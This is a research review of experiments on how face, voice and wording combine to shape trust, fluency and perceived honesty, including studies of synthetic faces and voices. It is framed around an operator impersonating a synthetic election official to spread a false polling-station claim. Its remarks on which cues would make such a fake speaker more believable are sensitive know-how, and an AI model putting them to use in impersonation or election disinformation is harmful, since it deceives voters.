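The better voice added 0.6 points when paired with the worse face but only 0.2 with the better one, an agreement effect of −0.4. The interaction was not significant (p of about 0.08). The 95% confidence interval, estimated from the test statistic and the rounded averages, runs from about −0.85 to just above zero. These ratings are compatible with purely additive effects, or with a good voice helping most when the face is poor. Any extra benefit from combining a good face with a good voice is likely to be very small.

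Mileva and colleagues conclude that the face matters more than the voice for trustworthiness. On average, the more trustworthy-looking face raised ratings by 1.0 points and the more trustworthy-sounding voice by 0.4. But the two sets of faces also differed more when rated on their own, by 1.7 points against 0.9 for the voices. Per point of that difference, the face added about 0.6 points and the voice about 0.5, so much of the face's apparent advantage came from the larger difference between the faces.

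#### Evidence for an interaction

*Dominant Voices and Attractive Faces* (Rezlescu, Penton and colleagues, 2015) provides the clearest evidence that the effects of face and voice do not simply add together. Face and voice contributed equally to judgments of trustworthiness, but they also interacted. *Social Perception of Faces* (Rezlescu, 2013), a doctoral thesis with an earlier account of the experiments, describes the interaction as super-additive, meaning that a trustworthy face and voice together scored higher than their separate effects predict.

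In the thesis version, 41 people recruited online rated 12 pairs of male faces and voices, three for each combination. Each voice produced a single vowel. The interaction between face and voice was significant (p = 0.003), and it remains significant after correcting for the three traits tested. Rezlescu ran the same test for attractiveness (p = 0.086) and dominance (p = 0.062). For trustworthiness, the interaction explained about half as much variance (partial eta squared = 0.20) as the face (0.39) or the voice (0.44).

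Mileva and colleagues suggest that their result differs because they used meaningful speech instead of vowels. The length of the recording can't be the whole reason, because Vives and colleagues found no interaction between face and voice using greetings of less than half a second, which were shorter than the vowels of about a second that Rezlescu asked speakers to produce. Greetings are still words, though, so the contrast between words and bare vowels could matter.

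Another possibility is that the rating scale produced both patterns. The faces in Rezlescu's experiment had low ratings on their own, averaging 3.9 in one group and 5.1 in the other, while those used by Mileva and colleagues averaged 4.6 and 6.3. When two pieces of evidence add exactly in log odds, their combined effect in percentages is larger than the sum of their separate effects if people start out doubtful, and smaller if they start out convinced. If people use a nine-point scale in a similar way, low-rated faces would tend to give a positive interaction and high-rated faces a negative one, which matches the direction of the two results. This is a guess, and the distortion should be mild because most of these ratings are near the middle of the scale.

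Rezlescu used only six faces and six voices in each category and averaged over them before testing, so a few unusual ones could have strongly influenced the result. Vives and colleagues used 24 of each, and their analysis allowed for differences between individual faces and voices, so their result deserves more weight, but it doesn't account for the interaction.

*The multimodal trust effects of face, voice, and sentence content* (2024) also reports interactions between channels. Twenty-six women judged the trustworthiness of a voice speaking a neutral or romantic sentence while they looked at a face. The experimenters varied the voice's pitch and the face's width-to-height ratio. This is weaker evidence for an agreement effect, because there is no agreed pitch or face width that signals trustworthiness, and the experiments by Mileva and colleagues showed that pitch may not affect perceived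 trustworthiness at all. An interaction between these features can mean that a given pitch sounds more trustworthy coming from one type of face, even if combining two favourable cues adds no extra trust.

#### What adding a name changes

Mileva (2025), in *Multimodal Person Evaluation*, studied what people spontaneously think of a stranger when given the stranger's face, voice and first name. Mileva collected about 45,000 descriptions, had people rate the most common traits, and looked for the broader dimensions behind the ratings. Approachability and competence emerged as dimensions whether people had only a name, only a voice, or all three cues. Mileva did not test for an interaction between face and voice, and concluded that how people integrate such cues still needs study.

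In the supplement to *Multimodal person evaluation*, people who had a stranger's name, face and voice gave high trustworthiness ratings mostly to the strangers they also found kind and friendly. When people had only a name, trustworthiness went with intelligence and hard work instead, and had almost nothing to do with seeming sociable. "Trustworthy" may therefore mean something closer to "competent" when a message carries only a name, and closer to "nice" when it also has a face and voice. That would complicate any comparison between channels, because a rise in trust after adding a face and voice could partly reflect a change in what people are rating.

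### Matching and mismatching attractiveness

The crossed experiments paired a face with a voice on every trial, but *ERP Evidence for Cross-Modal Effects on Attractiveness Perception* (Zhang, Wang and Li, 2026) also tested the voice alone. Thirty-one students heard a recorded "nihao" ("hello") and pressed a key to say whether the voice was attractive. The voice played either alone or with a face whose attractiveness was matching or opposite. An earlier group's ratings of all the faces and voices provided a standard for comparison.

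| | Voice alone | Matching face | Mismatching face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with earlier ratings | 85.5% | 85.5% | 81.8% |
| Average response time | 383 ms | 302 ms | 309 ms |

Participants answered about 75 to 80 milliseconds sooner when they saw a face, whether or not it matched the voice. The 7-millisecond difference between matching and mismatching pairs was not significant, so seeing a face at all seems to explain the faster answers.

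The drop from 85.5% to 81.8% could occur simply because faces influence how people judge voices, whether or not the two match. If an unattractive face makes people slightly more likely to call any voice unattractive, their answers will agree with the earlier ratings less often when the voice is attractive and more often when it is unattractive. The gap between matching and mismatching pairs therefore measures how strongly the face influenced the answer. An agreement effect like the one in the crossed experiments would require the face to influence answers more when the voice was attractive than when it was unattractive. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the face's influence differed between the two kinds of voice and found no difference.

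Matching faces did not raise agreement above the level for the voice alone, which is odd because a face that suggests the right answer ought to help. People tend to make more mistakes when they respond faster, and this may have cancelled the benefit. Zhang and colleagues also presented the voices without faces in separate blocks of trials, and participants may have approached those blocks differently.

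Brain recordings did differ depending on whether the face and voice were similarly attractive. About a tenth of a second after the voice began, scalp electrodes recorded a slightly stronger signal for matching pairs than for mismatching ones (−1.60 against −1.43 microvolts). A later signal, at 230 to 310 milliseconds, was stronger for mismatching pairs, but only if the voice was unattractive. The brain appears to register the match early, but in this experiment matching did not detectably improve people's judgments.

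### How large an effect could have escaped notice

A non-significant interaction is informative only if the experiment could have detected a real one. Vives and colleagues planned for about 25 participants per experiment, enough to detect a fairly large effect, and ended up with 25 to 42. From their standard errors, we can estimate how large an effect they could have missed. When people rated the whole person, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement effect ran from about −0.3 to 0.3 points with artificial faces and from about −0.15 to 0.3 with real ones.

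These intervals make a bonus of half a point unlikely, but they do not rule out one of 0.2 points, which would be over 40% of the voice's own effect in the experiment with real faces. A similar experiment would need roughly 500 participants instead of 42, and more faces and voices, to have a good chance of detecting a bonus of 0.1 points.

Vives and colleagues caution that their design may have hidden an interaction between face and voice. They used only fairly extreme faces and voices and paired each voice with an equally extreme face, so the cues either reinforced or cancelled each other exactly. It isn't obvious that this would hide a bonus for agreement, since a trustworthy face and voice together could still have scored higher than their separate effects predict. But the design does leave out ordinary faces and voices, which are the majority, and a second cue might matter most for those.

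Agreement in these experiments also means only that the face and voice give an equally good or bad impression. The photographs stayed still while the voices played, so there were no lip movements to match the sound and no changes of expression to match the tone. Good lip movements might make a face and voice seem to belong together, and so let each influence the other more, but these experiments could not test that. Emotional agreement is also not always an advantage. In an honours thesis, Donaldson (2023) had 89 people judge video clips in which the face and voice expressed the same emotion or different ones. Happy faces seemed more trustworthy than other faces, and neutral voices more trustworthy than other voices. If those effects add, the best combination is a happy face with a neutral voice, even though they express different emotions.

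### From trusting a person to believing a claim

If the effects are additive, improving the synthetic election official's voice would raise its rating by about the same amount whatever the face looks like. In Vives and colleagues' experiment with real faces, going from two untrustworthy cues to two trustworthy ones raised the rating by about 1.4 points, and nearly all of that came from the cues' separate effects. An operator could get about a third of the gain from the voice alone, without a matching face.

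It is unclear how much this would help the operator spread a false claim. A greeting and a vowel make no factual claim, and neither does the sentence used by Mileva and colleagues. Participants rated how trustworthy a stranger seemed, and their ratings had no consequences.

What a person says and does probably matters more than these first impressions. In *The multimodal trust effects of face, voice, and sentence content*, the sentence itself was an important predictor of trust in the voice. In four experiments with 803 participants in total, Masi and colleagues gave people an impression of someone based on behaviour and then introduced conflicting information. A new face or voice changed the impression, but new information about behaviour changed it more.

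## Why speakers whose words and behaviour match are believed

The strangers in the first-impression experiments spoke only a greeting, a vowel or a stock sentence, so their manner had little to match or contradict. When a speaker makes a claim, a match between words and manner could also make the message easier to process, and listeners could mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists many things that affect this felt ease, or processing fluency, such as the contrast between text and background, the legibility of handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of an accent. None of these makes a statement truer. But people seldom know exactly why something feels easy, so they attribute the feeling to whatever cause seems likely at the time. Someone wondering whether a statement is true tends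 to take the ease as a sign that it is.

ten Brinke and Weisbuch apply this idea to conversation. Listeners understand speech by combining the words with the speaker's tone, expression and gestures. When these all convey the same thing, combining them takes little effort and the message feels easy to understand. A listener who is judging the speaker's honesty then reads the ease as honesty. Earlier experiments support the first step, since people respond more slowly and make more errors when a speaker's gesture doesn't fit the word.

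If every step in the chain holds, a closer match between the synthetic election official's words and expression would by itself make the polling-station claim more believable. Neither weighted averaging nor adding log odds accounts for this effect.

### Rating the match between words and behaviour

ten Brinke and Weisbuch's first study used 78 videos, each about 40 seconds long, from a research database. Forty people described acquaintances they claimed to like, and for each speaker the researchers chose one true claim and one false one, later dropping two videos picked by mistake. Fourteen students rated how far each speaker's visible behaviour was inconsistent with the words, and the researchers reversed these scores to measure the match. Another 17 students rated how easy each video was to understand, and 30 more did the same for the transcripts. For perceived honesty, the researchers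 used the share of earlier viewers who had thought each speaker was telling the truth.

Viewers were more likely to believe speakers whose behaviour matched their words. The correlation was 0.34, so the match accounts for about 12% of the variation in belief between videos. Ease of understanding had these correlations with the other two measures:

| | Match between words and behaviour | Share of viewers who believed the speaker |
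|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding the video | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Ease of understanding the transcript | −0.03 | 0.20 |

How well speakers' gestures matched their words had no relation to how easy their transcripts were to follow. This helps rule out the possibility that people with fitting gestures also choose clearer words, and that the words alone made their videos easy to follow.

ten Brinke and Weisbuch then estimated how much of the link between match and belief runs through ease. Each extra point of match on the seven-point scale went with about 5 percentage points more viewers believing the speaker. Ease accounted for 1.8 of those points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 3.7. About two thirds of the link therefore remains unexplained by the proposed mechanism, though a rough measure of ease would also make its share look too small.

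This calculation, called a mediation analysis, can't establish the order of events, because nobody varied how well speakers' words and behaviour matched or how easy the speakers were to follow. A confident, lively delivery might make a speaker seem consistent, easy to follow and honest all at once. Ten Brinke and Weisbuch acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

Every speaker in the videos claimed to like someone, so only a warm manner matched the words. The ratings of match may therefore largely reflect warmth, which makes speakers more believable anyway. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, combined results from 153 sets of speakers and found that people were much less likely to suspect speakers with pleasant faces of lying (a correlation of −0.44 between facial pleasantness and perceived deception).

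Each speaker in the same database also recorded two claims to dislike someone, so the videos could be used to separate the two explanations. If the match itself matters, a cold manner should make those claims more believable, whereas if warmth matters, a warm manner should help claims of both liking and disliking. This test would use a crossed design like the one Vives and colleagues used for faces and voices, with words in place of the voice.

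### Delaying the sound

The second study, with the 600-millisecond delay, used 24 of these videos. It avoids the problem of warmth because a delay doesn't change the speaker's manner. Ten Brinke and Weisbuch recruited 107 people online and analysed the answers of the 95 who passed the attention checks. Each person rated 12 normal videos and 12 delayed ones.

On the six-point scale from "definitely lying" to "definitely telling the truth", the average rating was 3.79 for normal videos and 3.63 for delayed ones. The delay lowered ratings by 0.16 points, a statistically significant but small effect (d = 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation). The effect might be even smaller for typical videos, because the researchers chose only speakers whom between 35% and 65% of earlier viewers had believed, and viewers who are unsure about a speaker are probably the easiest to sway.

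Afterwards, ten Brinke and Weisbuch had 18 other people, not the original participants, rate how easy the videos were to understand. These raters gave the normal videos 5.00 out of 7 and the delayed ones 4.59. The delay therefore made speech feel harder to follow and speakers seem less honest, but the study doesn't show that the first effect caused the second.

A delay could lower trust just by being unexpected, as well as by annoying viewers or suggesting tampering. *Theory of deception judgments*, a 1990 dissertation, contrasts two accounts of how people detect lies. They may look for a fixed set of behaviours, or they may become suspicious when something departs from what they expect of that particular message. The dissertation's experiments supported both accounts, since people relied on averted gaze as well as on departures from what they expected. On the second account, a strange mismatch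 could arouse suspicion without making the message harder to understand.

ten Brinke and Weisbuch also suggest that the effect may depend on how carefully people are thinking. Their participants judged two dozen strangers in a row, which encourages quick reactions. A voter with a stake in the answer might think harder, and a mismatch might itself prompt closer attention to what the speaker is saying. In that case a badly synchronised official would do most damage to weak claims, and a true claim with good evidence might lose little.

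### Whether a mismatch reveals a lie

Viewers in the first study relied on the match between words and behaviour, even though it did not detectably separate honest speakers from dishonest ones. True claims scored 4.3 for match and false ones 4.1, a difference that was not significant. Viewers believed 65% of the true claims and 56% of the false ones, but the link between match and belief remained after ten Brinke and Weisbuch accounted for which claims were true. A speaker who improves the match is therefore believed more whether or not the claim is true, and viewers get no better at telling true claims from false ones.

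The study was too small to show that the match is worthless as a cue. With 78 videos it could reliably detect only a fairly large difference between true and false claims, of about 0.65 standard deviations. Hartwig and Bond's larger collection of studies suggests a real but smaller one:

| Impression of the speaker | Correlation with seeming deceptive | Correlation with actual deception |
|---|---|---|
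| Inconsistent or ambivalent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Pleasant face | −0.44 | −0.05 |

The first row covers any communication that seems internally inconsistent, including contradictions within the words. A correlation of 0.19 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between liars and honest speakers. Someone relying on this cue alone would be right about 58% of the time at best. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people seldom rely on the wrong cues, and that lies are hard to detect mainly because the available cues are weak. Inconsistency fits this conclusion better than a pleasant face, which had almost no relation to actual lying.

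Heinrich and Borkenau (1998), in *Deception and Deception Detection*, measured inconsistency between face and voice without asking observers to look for it. They filmed people lying or telling the truth, then showed some observers the film without sound and played others only the sound. Each observer described the speaker's personality. When speakers lied, the two groups' impressions of their agreeableness differed more, and speakers with larger differences seemed more dishonest. This difference was therefore a partial clue to lying.

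A lie might produce such a gap partly because people control some channels better than others. *Face and Tone of Voice in the Communication of Deception* (Zuckerman, Amidon and colleagues, 1982) describes earlier evidence that people can suppress or exaggerate a facial expression more successfully than a tone of voice. A person pretending to like someone may therefore smile convincingly and still sound cold.

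A synthetic official has no feelings to hide, so any mismatch between its words, voice and face comes from the software. Viewers who learned from human liars to distrust a mismatch would be relying on a cue that is only weakly connected with lying in people and not connected with it at all here. They might also distrust an honest message because poor software delivered it.

#### People who seem honest to everyone

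The match between words and behaviour is part of what psychologists call demeanour, the overall impression of sincerity a person gives. The communication researcher Timothy Levine reports that some speakers convince almost everyone while others regularly arouse suspicion, and that these impressions hold across audiences and even cultures. Levine and colleagues identified 11 indicators of a sincere manner that work together. Levine adds that, for most people, an honest demeanour does not correlate with actual honesty.

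The indicators work as a whole, which might suggest an agreement effect, but 11 favourable cues could also make a person very believable just by adding up. According to ten Brinke and Weisbuch, very little research, if any, has tested how different cues to deception interact. The practical risk is the same either way, because an operator can try several synthetic speakers and use the most believable one for every message, while most human liars are limited to their own demeanour.

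### When channels conflict

Older experiments on mixed messages tested which of two conflicting channels influences people more. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a 1978 study in which DePaulo and colleagues paired faces with voices whose words were unintelligible, leaving only the tone. People rated a positive face with a negative tone more favourably than a negative face with a positive tone, so the face had more influence.

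The result reversed in an experiment by Bugental and colleagues, which Zuckerman and colleagues also describe, in which the words were intelligible and agreed with the tone. A positive face with negative words and a negative tone came across less favourably than a negative face with positive words and a positive tone. Agreement between words and tone could explain this, but so could simply adding the effects of face, words and tone, if the face counts for more than either of the others alone but less than both together. Zuckerman and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people pay more attention to tone when it accompanies meaningful words.

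Suspicion also changes how much weight people give the face and the voice. In a further study, people who believed the speaker had lied gave the face less weight, relative to the voice, than people who believed the speaker never lied. Zuckerman and colleagues found a related pattern when they filmed 60 students describing people they liked, disliked, dominated or submitted to. When judges could both see and hear the students, their ratings followed the tone of voice more closely if the student was lying, and the face more closely if the student was honest.

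These experiments mostly measured how positive or dominant a message seemed, rather than whether people believed it. But they suggest that a voter who already suspects the official will listen more closely to the voice, and that a convincing face will then help the deception less.

### Poor sound without a mismatch

If matching speakers are believed because they are easier to take in, anything else that makes speech easier to take in should have a similar effect. Newman and Schwarz tested this in *Good Sound, Good Research* (2018), using identical content in good and poor sound quality. USC Today reports that 97 people each watched two short conference talks, one on physics and one on engineering, with good sound for one and poor sound for the other. When the sound was poor, they rated the talk as worse, the speaker as less intelligent and likeable, and the research as less important. A second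 experiment gave similar results with radio interviews, where there was no face for the sound to match.

Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025) also used sound alone in *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment*. They recorded people in situations such as a job interview or an insurance claim, made a tinny version of each recording, and played just one to each of several hundred listeners (Michigan Public, 2025). Listeners rated a job candidate more favourably when the sound was clear, even though the distorted speech was still comprehensible, as Barnstone (2025) notes in *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*.

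Listening effort also seems to affect how people judge speakers with accents. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, participants rated speakers as less warm and less competent on trials where they understood less or had to work harder to understand. One explanation is that listeners expect speakers to make themselves clear and blame them when they don't.

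These findings make the fluency account more plausible, but they also suggest that agreement between channels is only one way to make a message feel easy to process. An operator impersonating the official could improve the match between face and voice, or could choose a clearer voice and make an ordinary phone call. If that account is right, comparing a well-synchronised avatar with a poorly synchronised one would measure the effect of ease, which the operator could also increase within a single channel.

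A message that is easy to process doesn't always help the speaker. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue that this ease raises people's evaluations when it supports a belief they would like to hold and lowers them when it supports one they would rather avoid. A voter who dreads a longer trip might therefore react badly to a very clear announcement that the polling station has moved.

### Synthetic faces and voices

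Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, measured ease of watching and credibility in the same viewers, which ten Brinke and Weisbuch had not done. They ran three preregistered online experiments in the United States in 2023. Each participant watched one version of a video in which an actor explained how viruses work, then rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was on seven-point scales. The credibility score is the average of these three ratings. Participants also rated the experience of watching the video on a slider from 0 ("difficult") to 100 ("easy"), and said whether they thought someone had digitally altered it.

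In the first experiment, with 333 participants, the distorted version had a faint, drifting copy of the picture laid over the original. Distortion lowered ease from 87 to 57 and credibility from 6.2 to 5.8. That fits the fluency account, but suspicion could explain the drop in credibility equally well. Of those who saw the distorted version, 74% thought the video had been altered, compared with 14% of those who saw the original.

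The second experiment, with 355 participants, comes closest to repeating ten Brinke and Weisbuch's test. One group watched the video with the sound delayed by one second, and other groups saw the original, a version with a milder visual distortion or a version with an echo on the voice. Credibility averaged 5.81 with the delay, and neither credibility nor ease was significantly lower than with the original. The echo did not significantly reduce either, so this experiment also does not support Newman and Schwarz's finding about poor sound, though the echo may have been too mild to make the speech hard to follow.

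These null results don't contradict ten Brinke and Weisbuch. With about 90 people in each group, the experiment had roughly a 40% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.25, and less than 20% after correcting for multiple comparisons. Each person also rated only one video, and a single rating is noisier than an average over 12.

The delay did make viewers like the video less and find the speaker less vivid, and 41% thought someone had altered it, compared with 10% for the original. Any experiment that delays the sound, including ten Brinke and Weisbuch's, may therefore annoy viewers or make them suspect tampering.

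#### When the face, the voice or both are synthetic

In the third experiment, 365 people saw a recorded or synthetic face paired with a recorded or synthetic voice. The table gives the average credibility of each version and, in brackets, the share of viewers who thought someone had altered it. The credibility figures for the two mixed versions are estimates based on the p-values and the spread of ratings that Wegmann and colleagues report.

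| | Recorded voice | Synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded face | 6.18 (14%) | about 5.76 (32%) |
| Synthetic face | about 5.86 (42%) | 5.64 (54%) |

Only the fully synthetic version was significantly less credible than the original. Wegmann and colleagues conclude that the synthetic face harmed credibility more than the synthetic voice, but these estimates don't support that, since the voice alone lowered credibility at least as much as the face alone.

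Wegmann and colleagues did not test the agreement effect, but their design allows a rough estimate of it. The fully synthetic version scored 5.64, 0.2 points higher than the score of about 5.44 expected if the two losses added up. A higher score would be expected if viewers preferred a face and voice of the same kind. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.25 to 0.65, so the data are also compatible with no agreement effect.

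The clearest result is that viewers found the fully synthetic video less credible than the original but about equally easy to watch. A further statistical analysis indicated that any difference in ease was probably negligible, so a feeling of difficulty doesn't seem to have lowered the video's credibility. Wegmann and colleagues conclude that their experiments do not support the fluency account.

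The measure of ease was crude, however, because it was a single slider that many people pushed to one end or the other. It also measured how easy the video was to watch, whereas ten Brinke and Weisbuch asked how easy the speaker was to understand. Wegmann and colleagues didn't vary whether words and gestures conflicted in meaning, so the fluency account could still hold for such conflicts.

Suspicion fits the results of the third experiment better than difficulty does. In all three experiments, people who thought someone had altered the video rated it less credible, and the link was strongest in the third, with a correlation of −0.40. This too is only a correlation, so viewers who disbelieved the video for some other reason may then have suspected alteration.

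Wegmann and colleagues made the synthetic versions with 2023 software that generated the face at only 256 by 256 pixels. Current systems would probably arouse less suspicion, bringing a synthetic speaker closer to the credibility of an ordinary recording. Some doubt would remain, because 14% of viewers of the unaltered video in the third experiment thought someone had altered it, and another 39% weren't sure.

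## What a mismatched face and voice cost an artificial speaker

In the last experiment by Wegmann and colleagues, the fully synthetic speaker seemed slightly more credible than the separate losses in credibility from its face and voice would predict, though chance could easily explain the difference. If the difference is real, viewers may penalize speakers who combine a human face with a synthetic voice, or the reverse. Earlier researchers tested that idea more directly, using synthetic faces and voices so crude that nobody mistook them for human.

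### Half-human interviewers

Gong and Nass (2007), in *When a Talking-Face Computer Agent is Half-Human and Half-Humanoid*, made four talking heads from two faces and two voices. The human face and voice belonged to a drama student. The synthetic face was Baldi, an animated head, and the synthetic voice came from Festival, a speech program. For the mixed pairs, Gong and Nass used software to animate Baldi to fit the student's recording, and filmed the student mouthing along to the synthetic voice. Speech experts judged the lip movements about equally good in all four versions, so the mismatch in the mixed pairs was mainly that one part seemed human and the other synthetic.

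In the first study, one of these heads asked each of 80 students nine personal questions, such as what they felt most guilty about. The students typed their answers and then rated how much they trusted the interviewer. In the second study, another 80 students each listened to one of the heads review novels, with no text on the screen, and rated how likely they were to enjoy, recommend or buy each book. The table averages the results for men and women, and each figure is based on 20 people.

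| | Trust in the interviewer (1–7) | Words per answer | Interest in the books (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face, human voice | 4.96 | 17.7 | 4.7 |
| Human face, synthetic voice | 4.35 | 11.2 | 4.0 |
| Synthetic face, human voice | 4.30 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Synthetic face, synthetic voice | 4.96 | 11.3 | 3.2 |

The human voice raised trust by 0.61 points when it came from the human face and lowered it by 0.66 when it came from Baldi. The agreement effect was therefore about 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.0. On average, the choice of voice or face alone made almost no difference. Because the effect of the voice changed direction between the two faces, the rating scale can't have created the agreement effect.

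This is much larger than the agreement effects in the first-impression experiments by Vives and colleagues, which were all within 0.1 points of zero on a longer scale. Those experiments tested whether a face and a voice gave equally good impressions. An ordinary person can have a trustworthy face and an untrustworthy voice, but no one in real life speaks with Festival's synthetic voice.

The length of students' answers is weaker evidence that people prefer a matching face and voice. The fully human interviewer got much longer answers than the other three, although students said they trusted the fully synthetic one just as much. The fully synthetic interviewer got 2.3 more words per answer than the synthetic face, Baldi, with a human voice, a difference small enough to be chance. It got no more than the human face with a synthetic voice.

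In the second study the agreement effect disappeared. The estimate was about −0.5, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to 0.3, so a large benefit from matching is unlikely. The human voice raised interest in the books with either face, by 0.8 points with the human face and 1.3 with Baldi's. Students also rated their understanding of the reviews about 2.5 points out of 10 higher with the human voice, whichever face they saw. The reviews were 134 to 193 words long, and Gong and Nass conclude that when a message is hard to follow, a clear voice matters more than a match between voice and face.

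Interest in buying a book is the closest either study comes to measuring persuasion, so the second result is arguably more relevant to the polling-station claim than the first. In both studies, students took about 0.9 seconds longer over each question in the final questionnaire when they had seen a mismatched speaker. In the second study, the mismatch did not detectably reduce their interest in the books. A mismatch can evidently make a speaker harder to judge without making the message less effective, although time spent on a questionnaire is only an indirect measure of processing fluency, or how easy the speech was to take in.

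In both studies, women found the mismatched speakers stranger and more disturbing than the matching ones, while men's ratings showed no such pattern. Each study had 40 men and 40 women, all from one university course, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Whether an eerie speaker loses trust

Mitchell and colleagues (2011) paired human and artificial faces with human and artificial voices, and 48 participants judged the mismatched pairs eerier than the matching ones. Researchers connect such reactions with the uncanny valley, the idea that people like artificial figures more as they become more human-like, until the figures are almost human and seem eerie. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* concludes that one cause is inconsistent realism, such as artificial eyes in a human-like face. The evidence it reviewed did not support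 another proposed cause, uncertainty about whether a figure is human. A synthetic election official whose face and voice match well might therefore leave voters unsure whether the official is human without making them uneasy.

Eeriness matters for deception only if it changes what people trust or believe. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviews 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust, broadly defined to include credibility, persuasiveness and willingness to follow advice. Of the 41 that tested the link, 31 found that eeriness affected trust directly or under some conditions, and 10 found no effect. Most of the studies used pictures or recordings rather than live interaction, and only seven measured what people did as well as what they said.

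Eeriness played a small role in the persuasion studies reviewed here. Dai and MacDorman (2021) showed 441 people a consultation with a virtual doctor whose appearance ranged from a cartoon to real footage and whose manner was good or poor. People found the animated doctor eerier than the cartoon or the real one, but their intention to follow the advice was significantly affected only by the doctor's manner, not by eeriness. According to Alipour and colleagues, the study was too small to detect a modest effect of appearance on that intention. In an earlier experiment, Patel and MacDorman found that the content of the advice influenced compliance more than the doctor's appearance.

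Neither experiment tested whether realistic faces need realistic voices. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Alimardani and colleagues (2024) that did combine voices and appearances. A mismatch changed how human-like the agent seemed but had no significant effect on trust, perhaps because people cared more about the quality of its recommendations. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result using videos of a smart speaker or a humanoid robot talking in one of four voices, from less to more human. Both the body and the voice affected how human the agent seemed, but neither affected trust.

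Eeriness can still reduce trust. Alipour and colleagues also report an experiment by Weisman and Peña in which people saw a talking head made from their own face. Seeing it made them uneasy, and those who felt uneasy trusted AI-generated messages less. The safest reading is that a mismatch often changes how a speaker seems but only sometimes changes trust. Personal questions from a stranger, as in Gong and Nass's first study, may make people unusually wary and so more sensitive to anything odd.

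### Smiles and decisions

Ratings don't show whether people would act on what a mismatched speaker tells them. In *The Effect of Audio-Visual Smiles on Social Influence*, Torre, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) measured decisions instead. Visitors to a Dublin museum imagined they had crashed on the Moon and ranked items by how useful they would be for survival. A virtual character then disagreed, gave its own ranking with reasons, and let them rank the items again. The researchers measured the character's influence by how far visitors moved towards its ranking.

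The character smiled with its face, its voice, both or neither. A smile can be heard as well as seen, so a character can sound as if it is smiling while its face stays neutral, which a human speaker could hardly do. The three experiments had 597, 78 and 101 participants, and another 98 people rated the character's expressions online.

Torre and colleagues call their results exploratory. The results suggest that people perceive and react to a smile in both the face and the voice differently from a smile in only one. But smiling in both also means more smiling overall, so the difference could be just the sum of the separate effects of the two smiles.

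The experiments also involved no conflict of interest. Torre and colleagues presented the task as cooperative, so visitors had little reason to suspect that the character was misleading them. Someone who receives an unexpected message about a polling station has more reason to be cautious, and might treat a warm voice paired with a blank face as a warning.

When a speaker's face and voice express conflicting emotions, people may follow the channel they find more informative. Torre and colleagues describe experiments in which Mower Provost and colleagues combined an animated character's face showing one emotion with a human actress's voice expressing another. People mostly judged the character's emotion by the voice, probably because the face was less expressive. This is what we would expect if people give more weight to the more reliable channel. Such weighting may also explain why some mismatches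 do little harm, since a viewer who discounts a poor face can still believe the voice.

### A bonus for matching, or only a penalty for clashing

Gong and Nass's trust ratings fit two quite different accounts. An ordinary speaker might have a rating of about 4.96, with a mismatch costing about 0.6 points. Or the ordinary rating might be about 4.3, with a match adding 0.6. The first account is the asymmetry hypothesis, which holds that people penalise a mismatch they notice, while a good match only avoids the penalty:

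trust = face + voice − penalty for mismatch

The penalty for a mismatched face and voice falls to zero, its minimum, when viewers notice nothing wrong. In a crossed experiment, researchers can't distinguish this penalty from a bonus for a matched pair, so they need a different baseline to test the hypothesis.

Comparing a talking face with its voice alone partly tests the penalty account, since a voice alone has no face to clash with. Gong and Nass describe a 1996 experiment by Kiesler and colleagues in which people judged a human face with a synthetic voice more negatively than the same voice alone, as the account predicts. The human face may also make the voice's faults more noticeable, which is one way a mismatch can do harm.

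In an earlier experiment with 48 people, Nass and Gong compared talking faces with voices alone. Adding a synthetic face helped a synthetic voice and hurt a recorded human one. The same face had opposite effects, so its quality can't be the whole explanation. The improvement for the synthetic voice could reflect a bonus for matching, or just a benefit from having any face. If any face added 0.5 points and a mismatch subtracted 1.0, the synthetic voice would gain 0.5 and the human voice would lose 0.5, with no bonus for matching.

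*The Uncanny Effect of Speech* reports an experiment with a real face and two virtual versions of it, each shown both silent and with speech about as realistic as the face. Real speech improved impressions of the real face, while machine-like speech worsened impressions of the virtual faces. A synthetic voice can therefore make a synthetic face less appealing even when the two are about equally artificial. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from matching, because the voices may have been unpleasant enough to outweigh it, but it does show that matching can't be relied on to make up for a poor voice.

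#### Muting a child avatar

Salehi, Amouei Sheshkal and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Integration Challenges in Emotionally Expressive Child Avatars for Training Applications*, also compared silent and speaking faces. They were developing virtual children to train people who interview abused children. Seventy adults watched two photorealistic avatars express sadness, anger and joy, half of them with sound and half without. Both avatars spoke in synthetic voices of young adult women, because the available child voices sounded too young.

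People rated the facial expressions in every clip as more realistic without sound, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.53). Salehi and colleagues suggest that muting removed an adult voice that didn't suit the child's face. The advantage of silence was significantly larger for sadness than for the comparison emotion, but the estimate was very imprecise. This is weak evidence that a mismatched voice makes a face seem less realistic, and the mismatch was in age rather than between human and synthetic.

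Without the voice, ratings of how strongly the avatars expressed anger fell from 3.8 to 1.4 out of 5 for one avatar and from 3.1 to 2.2 for the other. The voices may have made the faces less realistic, but they also made the anger much easier to recognise. An operator who wanted an official to sound urgent might therefore accept an imperfect match between voice and face.

#### How far the asymmetry hypothesis holds

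Several results from other kinds of experiment fit the hypothesis that people penalise a mismatch rather than reward agreement. When ten Brinke and Weisbuch delayed the sound, truth ratings fell below those for an ordinary, synchronised recording. The near-zero effects of agreement for trustworthy faces and voices also fit, because those pairs contained no obvious fault to penalise. If agreement generally raised trust, it should have done so there too.

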